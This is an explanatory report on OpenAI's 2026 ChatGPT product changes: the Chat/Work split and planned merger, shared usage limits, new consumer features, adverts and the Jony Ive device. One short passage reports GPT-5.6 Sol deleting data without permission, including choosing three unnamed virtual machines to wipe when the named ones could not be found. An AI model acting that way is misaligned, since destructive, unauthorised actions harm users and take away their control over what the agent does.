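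Mac users also lost an app written specifically for the Mac, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT Classic应用将于2027年1月30日停用，OpenAI将合并Chat和Work标签页* (2026), which follows a report by 9to5Mac. The new app uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Electron lets one team make nearly the same app for Macs and Windows, which would have appealed to Simo after her complaints about too many "stacks". Many Mac users dislike Electron apps because they tend to use more memory and feel less like native Mac software.

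On the same day, OpenAI began to retire group chats, which let several people talk to ChatGPT together. Existing groups continued for a while, but nobody could start or join one. OpenAI had made the feature available to free and paying users worldwide only the previous November. *ChatGPT launches group chats globally* (Malik, 2025) reported that up to 20 people could take part, and that OpenAI expected friends and families to use the chats to plan trips and settle debates. Retiring group chats was a loss for social, everyday use, and it got far less attention than the end of Sora.

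### "Where did all my chats go?"

Users complained at once. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one person wrote that conversations about anything other than programming projects now appeared in "a tiny, unsearchable popup window". Another could not find projects (folders that keep related chats and files together), the library of saved files or custom versions of ChatGPT in the app. The first commenter expected many users to ask OpenAI "Where did all my chats go?", and suspected from the name "Classic" that the old app would not last.

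A few comments on a programmers' site are little evidence of how many people were unhappy. But the commenters understand software, and many use Codex. If they couldn't find last week's conversation, someone who uses ChatGPT mostly for recipes had little chance of finding theirs.

Sottiaux replied within days. "We didn't get everything quite right," he wrote, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. He said his team had spent the previous 24 hours reading feedback, studying usage and talking to users. They had found four problems:

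- People could too easily choose the most expensive settings, and OpenAI hadn't shown clearly how quickly these used up their allowance.
- OpenAI had redesigned the desktop app "in one bold move", which made chats and projects harder to find.
- Some existing arrangements in which several agents worked together had got worse.
- Bugs affected plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps, and other parts of the product.

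Only the second problem had much to do with ordinary conversation. OpenAI first helped the people who were running out of allowance by resetting the limits for Codex and Work twice in one day. It left chats and projects for an update the following week.

Codex users were confused too. After the update, their app showed a message saying that Codex was now the ChatGPT app. Some concluded that OpenAI was about to abandon the coding tool, just as people who used ChatGPT to chat feared for that feature. Sottiaux assured Codex users that it was "here to stay". The Decoder thought that experts might work out when to use Work rather than ordinary ChatGPT, but that most of OpenAI's nearly one billion users would find the distinction too confusing.

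More alarmingly, two people reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship model, had permanently deleted data without permission. OpenAI had described a similar case in its own safety documentation. A user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When the model couldn't find them under the names it had been given, it picked three others and deleted files on those, stopping only when the user objected.

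These seem to have been rare accidents in technical work, and OpenAI linked the behaviour to instructions that told the model to be especially persistent. But GPT-5.6 also powered Work, which could use people's own files with their permission. A bad answer in a chat does no harm until somebody acts on it, while an agent can do harm directly, so people who never wanted an agent had good reason to care which part of the app they were typing in.

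### The repairs of 16 July

OpenAI released its larger update on 16 July, a week after the launch, for every plan on Mac and Windows. The app now had a switch between ChatGPT and Codex. Inside ChatGPT, users could switch between Chat, "for quick questions and conversational help", and Work, for completing tasks. Recent conversations of both kinds appeared together in the sidebar, where users could sort, filter and pin them. The update also brought back projects, and users could start either kind of conversation inside one, so Work could use what they had already collected there.

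This answered the most basic complaints. One Hacker News commenter had wanted such a Chat mode in the app's switcher, and OpenAI added it a week later. People could still chat in the new app in July, but OpenAI had made the feature very hard to find. It seems to have done so through carelessness about people who mainly chat rather than a wish to be rid of them, since it put the Chat button at the top of the window so soon afterward.

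Some confusion remained. In late October, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* still had an entry headed "What's happening to regular ChatGPT?" The answer was that "the fast, familiar Chat experience is still available", followed by directions for finding it. According to the page, companies could switch off Work for their staff, but Chat would stay available either way.

By then, new models tended to reach Work before Chat. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work on 22 September, and brought GPT-6 to Chat on 7 October for subscribers and the next day for everyone else. The delay of about two weeks would matter little to most people. Meanwhile, Chat was gaining some of the abilities of an agent, which made the purpose of a second tab less clear. In mid-October, OpenAI let Pro subscribers who chose GPT-6 Pro in the Chat tab set several agents to work on one request. Later that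 month, people on every plan could connect an iCloud calendar and have ChatGPT change events in it.

### Joining Chat and Work

Brockman had already conceded that the new interface was rather messy. According to 凤凰网, he wanted to remove the Work tab by the end of the year and move its functions into ordinary ChatGPT. In early November, OpenAI emailed users that it would soon test a version combining the two. In *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, Mangalam (2026) described the aim as letting people ask questions and get things done without changing tabs.

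Anthropic had already combined its chatbot and its Cowork agent in September. Erard (2026), in *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave*, called OpenAI's plan a copy of Claude and expected it to make the desktop app much better. PCWPlus' *Az OpenAI egységes ChatGPT-élménnyé akarja összedolgozni a csetelést és a munkát* also presented OpenAI as the follower. But Brockman's remark about the Work tab came some months before November, so OpenAI may have reached the idea independently. The two companies had very similar products and had probably run into the same problem, that people don't sort their requests into chat and work before typing.

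At about the same time, the last remaining users of ChatGPT Classic on Mac and PC saw a banner announcing that the app would stop working on 30 January 2027, as Loupia (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d’OpenAI*. The announcement confirmed the suspicion about the name "Classic" in less than four months. Users' conversations would carry over to the new app.

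OpenAI had not really kept its promise to maintain the old app, either. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026) noted that Classic hadn't received a new model in a while. 凤凰网 added that it had become less reliable because newer models depended on features of the new app, such as the setting for how hard the model should think. People who had stayed with Classic for its simplicity therefore got older models too. By November, the new app was probably the better choice even for someone who only chatted.

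The merged version reached its first users in late November. PCWPlus had reported on 3 November that a small number of accounts already had it, but this was probably premature. Techkoll's *Open AI testar sammanslagna Chat- och Work-flikar i Chat GPT* (2026), a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a small group of Pro subscribers whose chats and tasks now counted towards one usage meter. Some subscribers had criticised the planned merger because they might reach their limits sooner. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT ha iniziato a unire Chat e Work, nonostante i feedback* stressed that OpenAI had gone ahead despite the criticism. The objections reported at this stage were mostly about the usage allowance, and few people seem to have wanted to keep the two tabs.

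Sottiaux wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to learn from the test before offering the new version more widely. On 29 November, the Hindi news site Jagran expected the wider rollout to begin in December. OpenAI does not appear to have started it in the first days of the month, so nearly everyone with both tabs still had to choose between them.

### Planning one family trip

If a mother had used ChatGPT to plan a week in Lisbon with two children and their grandmother, who can't manage many stairs, her experience would have depended heavily on which month she used it.

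In February she opens ChatGPT on any device and types the question into the single text box. ChatGPT suggests neighbourhoods without steep hills. She asks about the trams and changes her mind about the beach. On the free plan she can invite the grandmother into a group chat, where they compare flats and ChatGPT looks things up for both of them. Then she does the booking herself. With a Plus subscription she could ask an agent to try, but it might well stop after a few minutes without finishing.

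In the second week of July she installs the new desktop app and can't find the conversation from February, or finds it in a small pop-up window. After the fix on the 16th, it is back in the sidebar. She can still discuss the trip in Chat, or she can choose Work and have it read the flight offers in her email, compare the cost of four flats and put everything into a spreadsheet. Work asks for her approval before it does anything important. If she has kept her notes in a project, Work can use them. On her phone she has only Chat unless she pays for Plus or a more expensive plan. She can't start a new group chat with the grandmother on any plan.

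By late November, Chat can show the flats side by side and make a small calculator for splitting the bill. It can also check the dates against her iCloud calendar, even on the free plan. Plus subscribers can sign in to some websites through Work's browser, and OpenAI says they can then leave the agent to continue on its own, but they still have to make the request in the Work tab. If she is one of the few Pro subscribers in the test, she can talk about the trams and then say "book the second flat" in the same conversation. Pro subscribers, who pay $100 a month or more, can also share the itinerary as a page where other people can write and comment, which partly replaces the group chat.

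The November app is at least as good as the February one for talking about the trip, and usually better. Subscribers got most of the improvement in booking the trip, and the grandmother was easier to include in February.

### A general assistant, or work by default?

Merging the tabs would undo the worst mistake of July. Planning a holiday is both a conversation and a piece of work, so the mother in the example has no good reason to know which tab it belongs in. She didn't have to know in February, and she wouldn't have to with a single box. In that sense, the merger would restore the general assistant people were used to.

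But the assistant behind the box has changed. Brockman wanted to move Work's functions into ordinary ChatGPT, which would remove the tab and make the agent available in every conversation. How this feels will depend on how ChatGPT handles requests that could call for either a quick answer or a longer task. If someone asks what children might enjoy in Lisbon, a general assistant answers in a few sentences and perhaps offers to plan a day, while an app that defaults to work spends ten minutes researching and returns a formatted itinerary the person didn't request. Usage limits matter too, because people will chat less freely if they have to think about an allowance before asking a follow-up question, although OpenAI was expected to leave quick Instant chats out of the shared limit.

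The choice of Pro subscribers as testers is somewhat concerning. They pay at least $100 a month and are the most likely to want long tasks done. If OpenAI adjusts the merged app to suit them, it may conclude that people want an agent to take over sooner than most actually do. OpenAI would learn more about conversation from users who never opened the Work tab.

OpenAI's changes to Chat in October are more encouraging. It let GPT-6 answer with diagrams, comparisons and small tools, but also let the model choose plain text when that worked best. An app that was equally restrained about starting tasks would be a better general assistant than the February version. This seems the likelier outcome, if only because OpenAI learned from the uproar in July how quickly people notice when their chats are hard to reach. For free users on phones, the merger may change very little at first because they had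 no Work tab to merge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* page still listed Work on mobile only for Plus and the more expensive plans.

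## Shared usage limits and what paying chat users get

OpenAI's plan to combine Chat and Work included combining their usage allowances. This may matter more than the tabs did to people who pay mainly to chat. A $20-a-month Plus subscriber had one allowance for chatting with ChatGPT's slower, more careful models and another for Work and Codex. In November, OpenAI announced that a single allowance would replace both on the Plus, Pro and Business plans from December.

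### Tokens, windows and weeks

A token is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. AI models read and write in tokens, and a task that takes more of them uses more of the allowance. Comparing forty contracts takes far more tokens than answering a question about a recipe. A more powerful model or a higher thinking setting also uses up the allowance faster.

Plus subscribers have a weekly limit in Work and Codex, and a five-hour limit that stops them from using the whole week's allowance at once. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model when it came out in September, each five-hour window begins with the first message after the last one ended. Someone who starts at 9 a.m. and reaches the five-hour limit by 10:30 has to wait until 2 p.m., even with most of the week's allowance left. Subscribers who don't want to wait can buy credits for extra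 use or, in some countries, pay for an immediate reset.

The guide also estimates how many messages a Plus user can send in five hours. The prices in the last column come from OpenAI's price list for customers who pay by the token.

| Model | Messages in five hours on Plus | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 45 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 to 160 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15 to 150 | $10 |
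| GPT-6 Luna | 350 to 3,000 | $0.50 |

The ranges are wide because a "message" can be a small correction or an instruction that takes an agent an hour to carry out. A task uses up allowance even if the agent fails at it. OpenAI's support staff can't investigate why someone on a personal plan ran out early, so subscribers have to trust that their usage was measured correctly.

OpenAI limited chat by messages rather than tokens. In the spring, Plus subscribers could send up to 3,000 messages a week to the thinking model of the time, according to PAS7 Studio, a software company citing OpenAI's help pages. The figure is second-hand and out of date, but it comes to more than 400 messages a day, so few people who only chatted are likely to have reached the limit.

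### Looser in July, tighter in August

Codex had five-hour windows by May, as OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* shows. Around 13 July, a few days after it launched Work, OpenAI temporarily removed them for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. The weekly limit stayed, so people could use up a week's allowance in an afternoon. OpenAI had also made GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, which gave users about 10% more usage, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026).

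On 25 August OpenAI restored the five-hour window for Plus. Thibault Sottiaux said this would help the company manage its compute while keeping the weekly limits "generous". He described Plus subscribers as relatively casual or new users, who often exceeded their weekly limit by accident and were then confused (post relayed in Android Authority's *Bad news*, 2026). OpenAI softened the change by resetting everyone's weekly usage that day (Goel, *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*, 2026).

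His explanation is only partly convincing. A window stops a beginner from using up a week's allowance on Monday morning, but a clear warning might do that too. OpenAI's more pressing reason was probably to spread the demand on its chips over the day, which a warning would not do.

Pro subscribers stayed exempt from the window. Sottiaux had said it might return for them within a couple of months, but in early December they still had only a weekly limit. In October OpenAI planned to cut the Work and Codex allowance on the $200 Pro plan. After subscribers protested, it dropped the plan and instead doubled the limits on all the Pro plans and on Business Premium, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. That autumn, the window returned for Plus subscribers, who also received a few free resets.

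None of this affected conversation in Chat, which still had its own limits.

### One allowance from December

Under the new system described in OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens. "Instant chat will not draw from your usage," the company promised. Sunil reported that, according to a spokesperson, Instant conversations would stay unlimited even after subscribers had used up everything else. Conversations with the thinking models, deep research (long reports that ChatGPT compiles from many sources), Work and Codex would all count toward the allowance.

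The biggest loss for paying users is a separate ChatGPT allowance to fall back on. Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that someone could previously use up the Codex allowance on building an app and still discuss ideas with ChatGPT's thinking models. With shared limits, a long coding session could leave too little for that discussion.

OpenAI has not published the size of the shared allowance, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose advanced chat used to come with 60 units a week, and Work and Codex with 100. Maya only chats and uses 40 units a week. Tom chats just as much but also wants 100 units for coding.

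| Invented weekly units | Maya, who only chats | Tom, who chats and codes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to use | 40 | 140 |
| Separate allowances of 60 and 100 | 20 left for chat | 20 left for chat, none for coding |
| Shared allowance of 160 | 120 left | 20 left |
| Shared allowance of 120 | 80 left | 20 short |

If OpenAI adds the two allowances together, nobody gets less in total, and Maya gains because she can now use her untouched coding allowance for chat. If the shared allowance is smaller than the sum, Tom has to cut back, and if he codes first, he will have to cut back on chat. Maya would have less room than before only if the whole shared allowance were smaller than her old chat allowance.

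SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, tested the main subscriptions in October and estimated that a month's agent use of GPT-6.1 Sol on Plus would cost $211 at the prices developers pay, according to 虎嗅网's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026). That is about $49 a week. To answer an ordinary question, the model might read 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation and write 2,000 tokens, including its thinking. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, that answer would cost 3 cents. The Work and Codex allowance alone would cover about 1,600 such questions a week, or 230 a day.

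That is fewer than the 3,000 reported in the spring, but far more than most people ask. The lengths are guesses, and OpenAI may not deduct usage in proportion to its prices. Even if the estimate were three times too high, someone who only chats could still ask more than 70 questions a day.

Counting tokens does make long conversations use more of the allowance. When OpenAI counted messages, a question about a whole manuscript used no more than a question about a single sentence. If a novelist keeps 50,000 tokens of draft in the conversation, roughly 37,000 words, the model rereads it with each message. On the same assumptions, each answer costs about 12 cents, four times as much as before, though much less if the lower rate for recently read text applies. Among people who only use chat, those who write books with ChatGPT have the most reason to worry.

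### Five messages and a billing error

OpenAI's lowest estimate, five messages in five hours, is for GPT-6 Astra and applies only to Work and Codex. Plus subscribers could not choose Astra in the ordinary chat window, as Notebookcheck explained in September. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, should allow somewhat more than five messages, since Sottiaux said it makes an allowance last longer than its predecessor did.

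The usage limit could still affect conversation after the merger. If OpenAI keeps the five-hour window for the shared allowance, a Plus subscriber who runs a few demanding Astra tasks in the morning could have only Instant until the afternoon.

OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that users could "get more done within your usage limits". About a week later, Sottiaux admitted that OpenAI had been undercounting most people's usage. As a result, "the same work will use more of your plan’s usage allowance", as quoted in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026). People would reach their limits 40% faster with GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster with GPT-6.2 Sol than they had the week before.

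If 40% faster means each task uses 40% more of the allowance, an allowance that would have lasted seven days with Astra now lasts five. With Sol, an allowance that would have lasted five days now lasts four. Subscribers lost a discount OpenAI hadn't intended, but both models still used less of the allowance than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026).

OpenAI did not charge anyone for the difference. It gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one free reset, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). OpenAI's guide to Astra confirms that Business customers could also use a faster mode at the normal rate until the end of the year. Sottiaux announced the percentages on X.

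The billing error had little to do with conversation. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* that GPT-6.2 Sol had been answering paying subscribers' questions in the Chat tab since 23 November, but that casual users were not expected to notice much difference. Chat still had separate limits, but under a shared allowance, a similar correction would also reduce the time people have for advanced conversation.

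### Threats to cancel

Subscribers began complaining about the shared allowance weeks before the billing error. TechRadar's 3 November column *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* predicted that many paying customers would dislike the trade-off. When Sottiaux announced the first test of the merged app, one person replied on X that OpenAI was killing "the only feature that keeps ChatGPT sort of valuable" as a subscription.

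虎嗅网, a Chinese technology site, collected several more complaints. A post against the merger in Reddit's Codex forum drew more than 300 comments. One person there kept paying for ChatGPT mainly because Chat still worked when only 1% of the Codex allowance was left. Another, a subscriber of over two years who used ChatGPT up to eight hours a day, had already bought a Google AI subscription and planned to cancel ChatGPT as soon as the change arrived. On OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber who writes novels with ChatGPT objected to the single allowance and to letting ChatGPT decide how to handle each request, and offered to pay more to keep the old Chat.

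OpenAI answered that most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than they do now, though its spokesperson conceded that a small fraction of the heaviest users might reach their limits sooner. Support staff told worried subscribers that they could stay on ChatGPT Classic at first, but that option ends when the old app closes on 30 January.

The complaints don't reliably show what subscribers in general think. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so the Reddit thread has fewer than one comment per 100,000 subscribers. Most people who post in a Codex forum write code, and coders are the most likely to use up both of the old allowances. If Sottiaux was right in August that Plus subscribers are mostly casual or new users, few of them use the service eight hours a day.

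The heavy users do understand their own position, though. The person down to 1% of a Codex allowance will lose the fallback unless OpenAI makes the shared allowance large enough to replace it. The novelist's complaint is more relevant to people who pay for chat, because the novelist may never write code. Protests by a minority can also work, as the $200 Pro subscribers found in October.

OpenAI's answer is probably true, since the company can see how much everyone uses and is well placed to predict who will run out. But OpenAI is promising less than it seems to, because many subscribers never reach a limit now and the promise would hold for them almost whatever it does. The promise could also hold for "most users" and still leave many people unhappy, since 2% of 50 million is a million. The news site Decrypt asked whether subscribers would keep the equivalent of both old allowances or get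 less for the same price. OpenAI had not replied by the time Decrypt published, according to Free Press Journal.

Subscribers who want more agent work for their $20 a month could switch to Anthropic's Claude Pro. SemiAnalysis estimated that it provided $1,178 worth of use a month with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $211 on ChatGPT Plus. The gap was much narrower for the two companies' most powerful models. These estimates assume that subscribers use their full allowance, mostly on agents, so they matter little to someone who asks a dozen questions a day.

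The same assumption explains why OpenAI measures usage so carefully. In June, SemiAnalysis found that a $200 ChatGPT Pro account could use about $14,000 worth of tokens in a month at the prices developers pay. 虎嗅网 estimates that this usage might cost OpenAI more than $4,000, and compares AI subscriptions to gyms, which rely on members who rarely come.

### Who has to ration conversation

OpenAI does not appear to have extended the shared allowance beyond its Pro testers by 5 December. Its guide still described the message limits for GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra offered in Chat, as separate from the Work and Codex allowance.

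The wider rollout will not affect free users, because it doesn't cover them and their text conversations have had no limit since August. It also won't affect casual chat on the paid plans, such as questions about recipes, trains or birthday presents, as long as people use Instant.

But many people who pay $20 a month want the slower models as well as Instant, for help with a difficult letter from a tax office or a long argument about a novel. Those conversations will now use the same token allowance as spreadsheets and code. This hardly matters to someone who uses only Chat, but someone who does both will have to choose between them or pay for more. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* lists Codex, Work and tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint among the extras that subscribers can currently buy with credits. If OpenAI adds advanced conversation to that list,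 people who run out could pay to continue talking.

It may also become harder to tell which conversations count toward the usage limit. OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained whether an answer will count if Instant automatically switches to a setting that uses more reasoning, as it can on Business plans. In the merged app, a question about Lisbon could also become an agent task. Subscribers will be able to see their remaining allowance in the settings, but a warning before an answer uses a lot of it would be more useful.

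## What OpenAI went on building for everyday users

OpenAI released dozens of consumer features after March 2026, contrary to the critics' predictions, and most reached the free plan. But from August it released far more features for work and errands, so features for conversation became a smaller share of the total.

### Talk and personal life

On 16 March, the day the Wall Street Journal reported Fidji Simo's warning about side quests, OpenAI released an update that reduced teasers in ChatGPT's answers, such as "You'll never believe…". On 5 May it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for everyone, including free users. It described the new answers as more accurate and more direct, with fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and gratuitous emojis. It revised the model twice in the next two months, the second time to help people making decisions, asking for advice or planning something. These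 descriptions are OpenAI's own, so they are better evidence of its aims than of its results.

The biggest change to conversation was GPT-Live-1, a voice model OpenAI released on 8 July, the day before it launched ChatGPT Work. The model can listen and speak at the same time, which makes interrupting it feel more natural. It can also search the web, use memory and show pictures as it talks. Subscribers got the full model and free users got a smaller one. Business, Enterprise and university customers got neither at launch, even though OpenAI was supposed to be putting business first.

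In September OpenAI set daily limits of three hours for Plus and 15 hours for the $100 Pro plan, but no limit for the $200 Pro plan. People on Go had to move to the smaller model. On 10 November OpenAI reported that voice use had nearly doubled since July, though it gave no figures and ChatGPT's whole audience had been growing too. It planned to retire its two older voice modes on 11 December, except that one would remain for live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live can't do yet.

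In May, OpenAI also began rolling out trusted contact, a feature that lets an adult name someone who agrees to be alerted in a crisis. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT may notify the contact and encourage them to check in. This could save lives, but it only helps people who set it up beforehand, and someone who is very isolated may have nobody to name.

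On 15 May, OpenAI launched a personal finance feature that lets people in the United States connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then shows their spending, bills and investments on one page, and can use this information to answer questions such as whether the user can afford a bigger flat. It can't move money, pay bills or file taxes. OpenAI gave the feature to Pro subscribers first, to Plus subscribers on 26 June and to free users on 2 October, four and a half months after the launch.

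OpenAI included free users when it opened ChatGPT Health more widely in July. American adults can connect medical records and data from Apple Health, then ask what a blood test means or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says it doesn't use these records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target adverts. In September it changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT could consult the data without asking each time. More than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen this setting, according to OpenAI.

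Many of the other releases were small and unrelated to business. People could discuss the World Cup with ChatGPT in June and revise for exams with quizzes from August and flashcards from September. They could also turn a photo of their dog into stickers, though few people were likely to become high-compute users that way. In July ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe, where people could use it without an account.

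### Errands and tasks

Free users mostly got features for errands that fit into an ordinary chat. From June, people in the United States could ask ChatGPT for current job listings, and people everywhere could have it lay out a CV in English. From August, users on every plan could ask for a restaurant table, see available times from OpenTable and similar services, and choose one to book. Work doesn't include this restaurant search. In October, OpenAI added a button that uses a selfie to show how clothes might look on the user.

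OpenAI offered agents that could run errands on their own mainly to subscribers. When it let Work use websites that require a login, its examples included renewing a passport, booking an appointment at a US driving-licence office and signing up for electricity in a new flat. These examples suited ordinary people much better than the budget variances and marketing briefs of the July launch, but only Plus and Pro subscribers could try them. Dots, the agents that keep working between conversations, were available to even fewer people. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the United States text their dot.

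### Pictures and memory

Some features are as useful at home as at work. Four weeks after announcing the end of Sora, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on every plan. A parent can use it to make a party invitation, and a shop can use it to make a poster. On paid plans, the model can also take time to plan and refine a picture before producing it. Images 2.5 followed on 8 September with sharper detail, faster results and templates. It also lets people draw a rough sketch on their phone and have ChatGPT finish it, so a child's drawing can become a polished picture, though not an animated one.

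Memory lets ChatGPT use what it has learned about someone in later conversations. In May OpenAI improved how it used past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers, and let people on all consumer plans see which memories had shaped an answer and correct them. In June ChatGPT began updating its memories automatically. If someone mentions a new job, for example, it should stop giving advice about their old boss. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States got this first, with twice the previous memory capacity, and OpenAI said that free users and other countries would follow within weeks. Thibault Sottiaux's personal agent would need a good memory, but memory also helps people who want advice without having to explain their family each time.

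### Counting the releases

OpenAI's release notes allow a rough count for April to October. Each separately headed item counts as one release if it gave people on at least one individual plan a new or better feature or model. The count leaves out:

- retirements, adverts, prices and usage allowances
- account, security and permission settings
- anything only for organisations, or for professionals such as doctors

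Voice, the answers in Chat, private chats, learning, health and personal finance count as talk and personal life. Coding, shopping, booking, using other apps and making work documents count as errands and tasks. Memory, image generation, file storage and general changes to the app count as both. A few other items fit more than one category and were grouped by what seemed to be their main use.

| Kind of release | April to July | August to October | Total | Share |
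|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk and personal life | 14 | 14 | 28 | 27% |
| Errands and tasks | 14 | 33 | 47 | 45% |
| Both | 15 | 14 | 29 | 28% |
| All | 43 | 61 | 104 | 100% |

OpenAI kept up its pace on features for conversation and personal life, releasing 14 in the first four months and another 14 in the next three. But releases for errands and tasks rose from an average of between three and four a month to 11. These figures slightly overstate the rise, because ten of the releases came on one day, 29 September, when OpenAI announced dots and much else. Nine of the 47 task releases were for Codex alone, and people who don't write code could ignore them.

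The table gives a sticker pack the same weight as GPT-Live, and it doesn't show which users got each release. Many of the releases for errands and tasks excluded free users, compared with only a handful of those for conversation and personal life.

### Where the adverts are

Free users also got adverts. OpenAI confirmed its plans on 16 January, after the code red had delayed them, and began a US trial on 9 February, according to PPC Land. At first, only signed-in adults on Free and Go saw the adverts. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that by May advertisers could also reach Americans who used ChatGPT without signing in.

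The adverts then spread quickly. OpenAI began showing them in Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and in Britain in June. It added 31 countries in late August, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). By 23 September the total was more than 60, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*, and on 21 October its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave a total of 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, but its own figures of 63 countries in September and 26 more in October add up to 89. Plus and the more expensive plans still have no adverts.

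OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains how the system chooses an advert. It uses the current conversation, so someone planning a new kitchen might see an advert for tiles. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may also use their other activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI labels the adverts and keeps them separate from the answers. It says that the adverts don't influence the answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations.

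In October OpenAI announced a test of picture adverts that would appear while people waited for ChatGPT to generate an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)). According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also has a system that checks whether a conversation is suitable for adverts, which is meant to keep them away from emotionally vulnerable people and sensitive subjects.

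### About a dollar a year

Adverts let OpenAI earn money from people who will never pay for ChatGPT, as long as they keep coming back to talk. That gives the company a commercial reason to keep the product good for casual conversation.

This works against Simo's aim of turning users into high-compute customers. Among users who see adverts, OpenAI earns most from those who chat often but use little compute, and a free user who upgrades to Plus stops seeing adverts. At the end of August, OpenAI reported an advertising run rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users, or about a dollar a year per user. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, so at that rate one more subscriber would bring in more revenue than 200 more free users.

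But a dollar buys a lot of chat. Free users get GPT-6 Luna, for which OpenAI charges developers $0.50 per million tokens of output. A dollar therefore covers about a thousand answers of 2,000 tokens, or nearly three a day for a year. Processing the user's messages and earlier answers costs extra, but OpenAI presumably pays less than its own list price. A dollar would buy very little agent work. Adverts could plausibly pay for much of the free chat, but they give OpenAI no reason to offer free users more agent time.

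In August, OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for Free and Go, the two plans with adverts, and extended advertising to most of Europe. OpenAI didn't say the two decisions were connected, but unlimited chat is easier to justify when some of it brings in money.

Some conversations are worth more to advertisers than others, though. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that OpenAI sees "commercial intent" in only 20% of users. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a sale. A long conversation about grief earns OpenAI nothing then, and the company says it tries to keep adverts out of such conversations anyway. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI more reason to encourage conversations about kitchens and holidays than about novels.

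Advertising could also tempt OpenAI to keep people talking for longer than they want to. There was little sign of this in the spring, although OpenAI was already selling adverts. The March update cut the teasers that invited users to ask another question, and GPT-5.5 Instant asked fewer needless questions.

OpenAI does not seem to have addressed the tension directly. The closest it has come is calling advertising "one pillar" of a business that also includes subscriptions and sales to companies and developers, and saying that adverts help keep the free version available. That is reasonable, since a company can earn money from different people in different ways, but it doesn't explain who gets the compute when there isn't enough for everyone. Advertising probably had little influence on that decision in 2026, because its run rate in August was only about 2% of OpenAI's total run rate a month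 later. But advertising's run rate had grown tenfold in five months, from the $100 million that PPC Land reports for late March.

### A speaker without a screen

OpenAI kept its hardware project with Jony Ive through the cuts. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the first product has a camera, a battery and parts that move by themselves. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*, which also cites Bloomberg, says it is shaped like a doughnut and will cost more than $300. In July, Greg Brockman promised that a "family of devices" was "coming soon" (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*).

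The latest reported plan is to show the first device in 2026 and sell it in 2027. As of July, Apple's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets had not changed those dates (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). OpenAI countersued in late November, making the same accusation against Apple (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI countersues Apple and accuses it of stealing trade secrets*). OpenAI does not appear to have unveiled the speaker by 5 December, so it had less than four weeks left to do so in 2026.

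Simo's reasons for dropping side quests apply less to a speaker than to Sora. Designing a speaker takes money and engineers but not much compute, and a device that people keep in the kitchen might give OpenAI the lasting advantage that Benedict Evans found it lacked. Without a screen, a speaker is also poorly suited to tasks like checking a spreadsheet, so most owners would presumably use it for conversation.

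## How people use ChatGPT, and whether they left

From August, OpenAI released mostly features for errands and tasks. About two-thirds of the messages people sent from their own ChatGPT accounts in September 2026 had nothing to do with work, but the messages suggest that these features could still be useful to them, because much of private life also consists of getting things done.

### What people type

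*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the subject. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and others were academic economists. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, their sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, all by adults on consumer plans.

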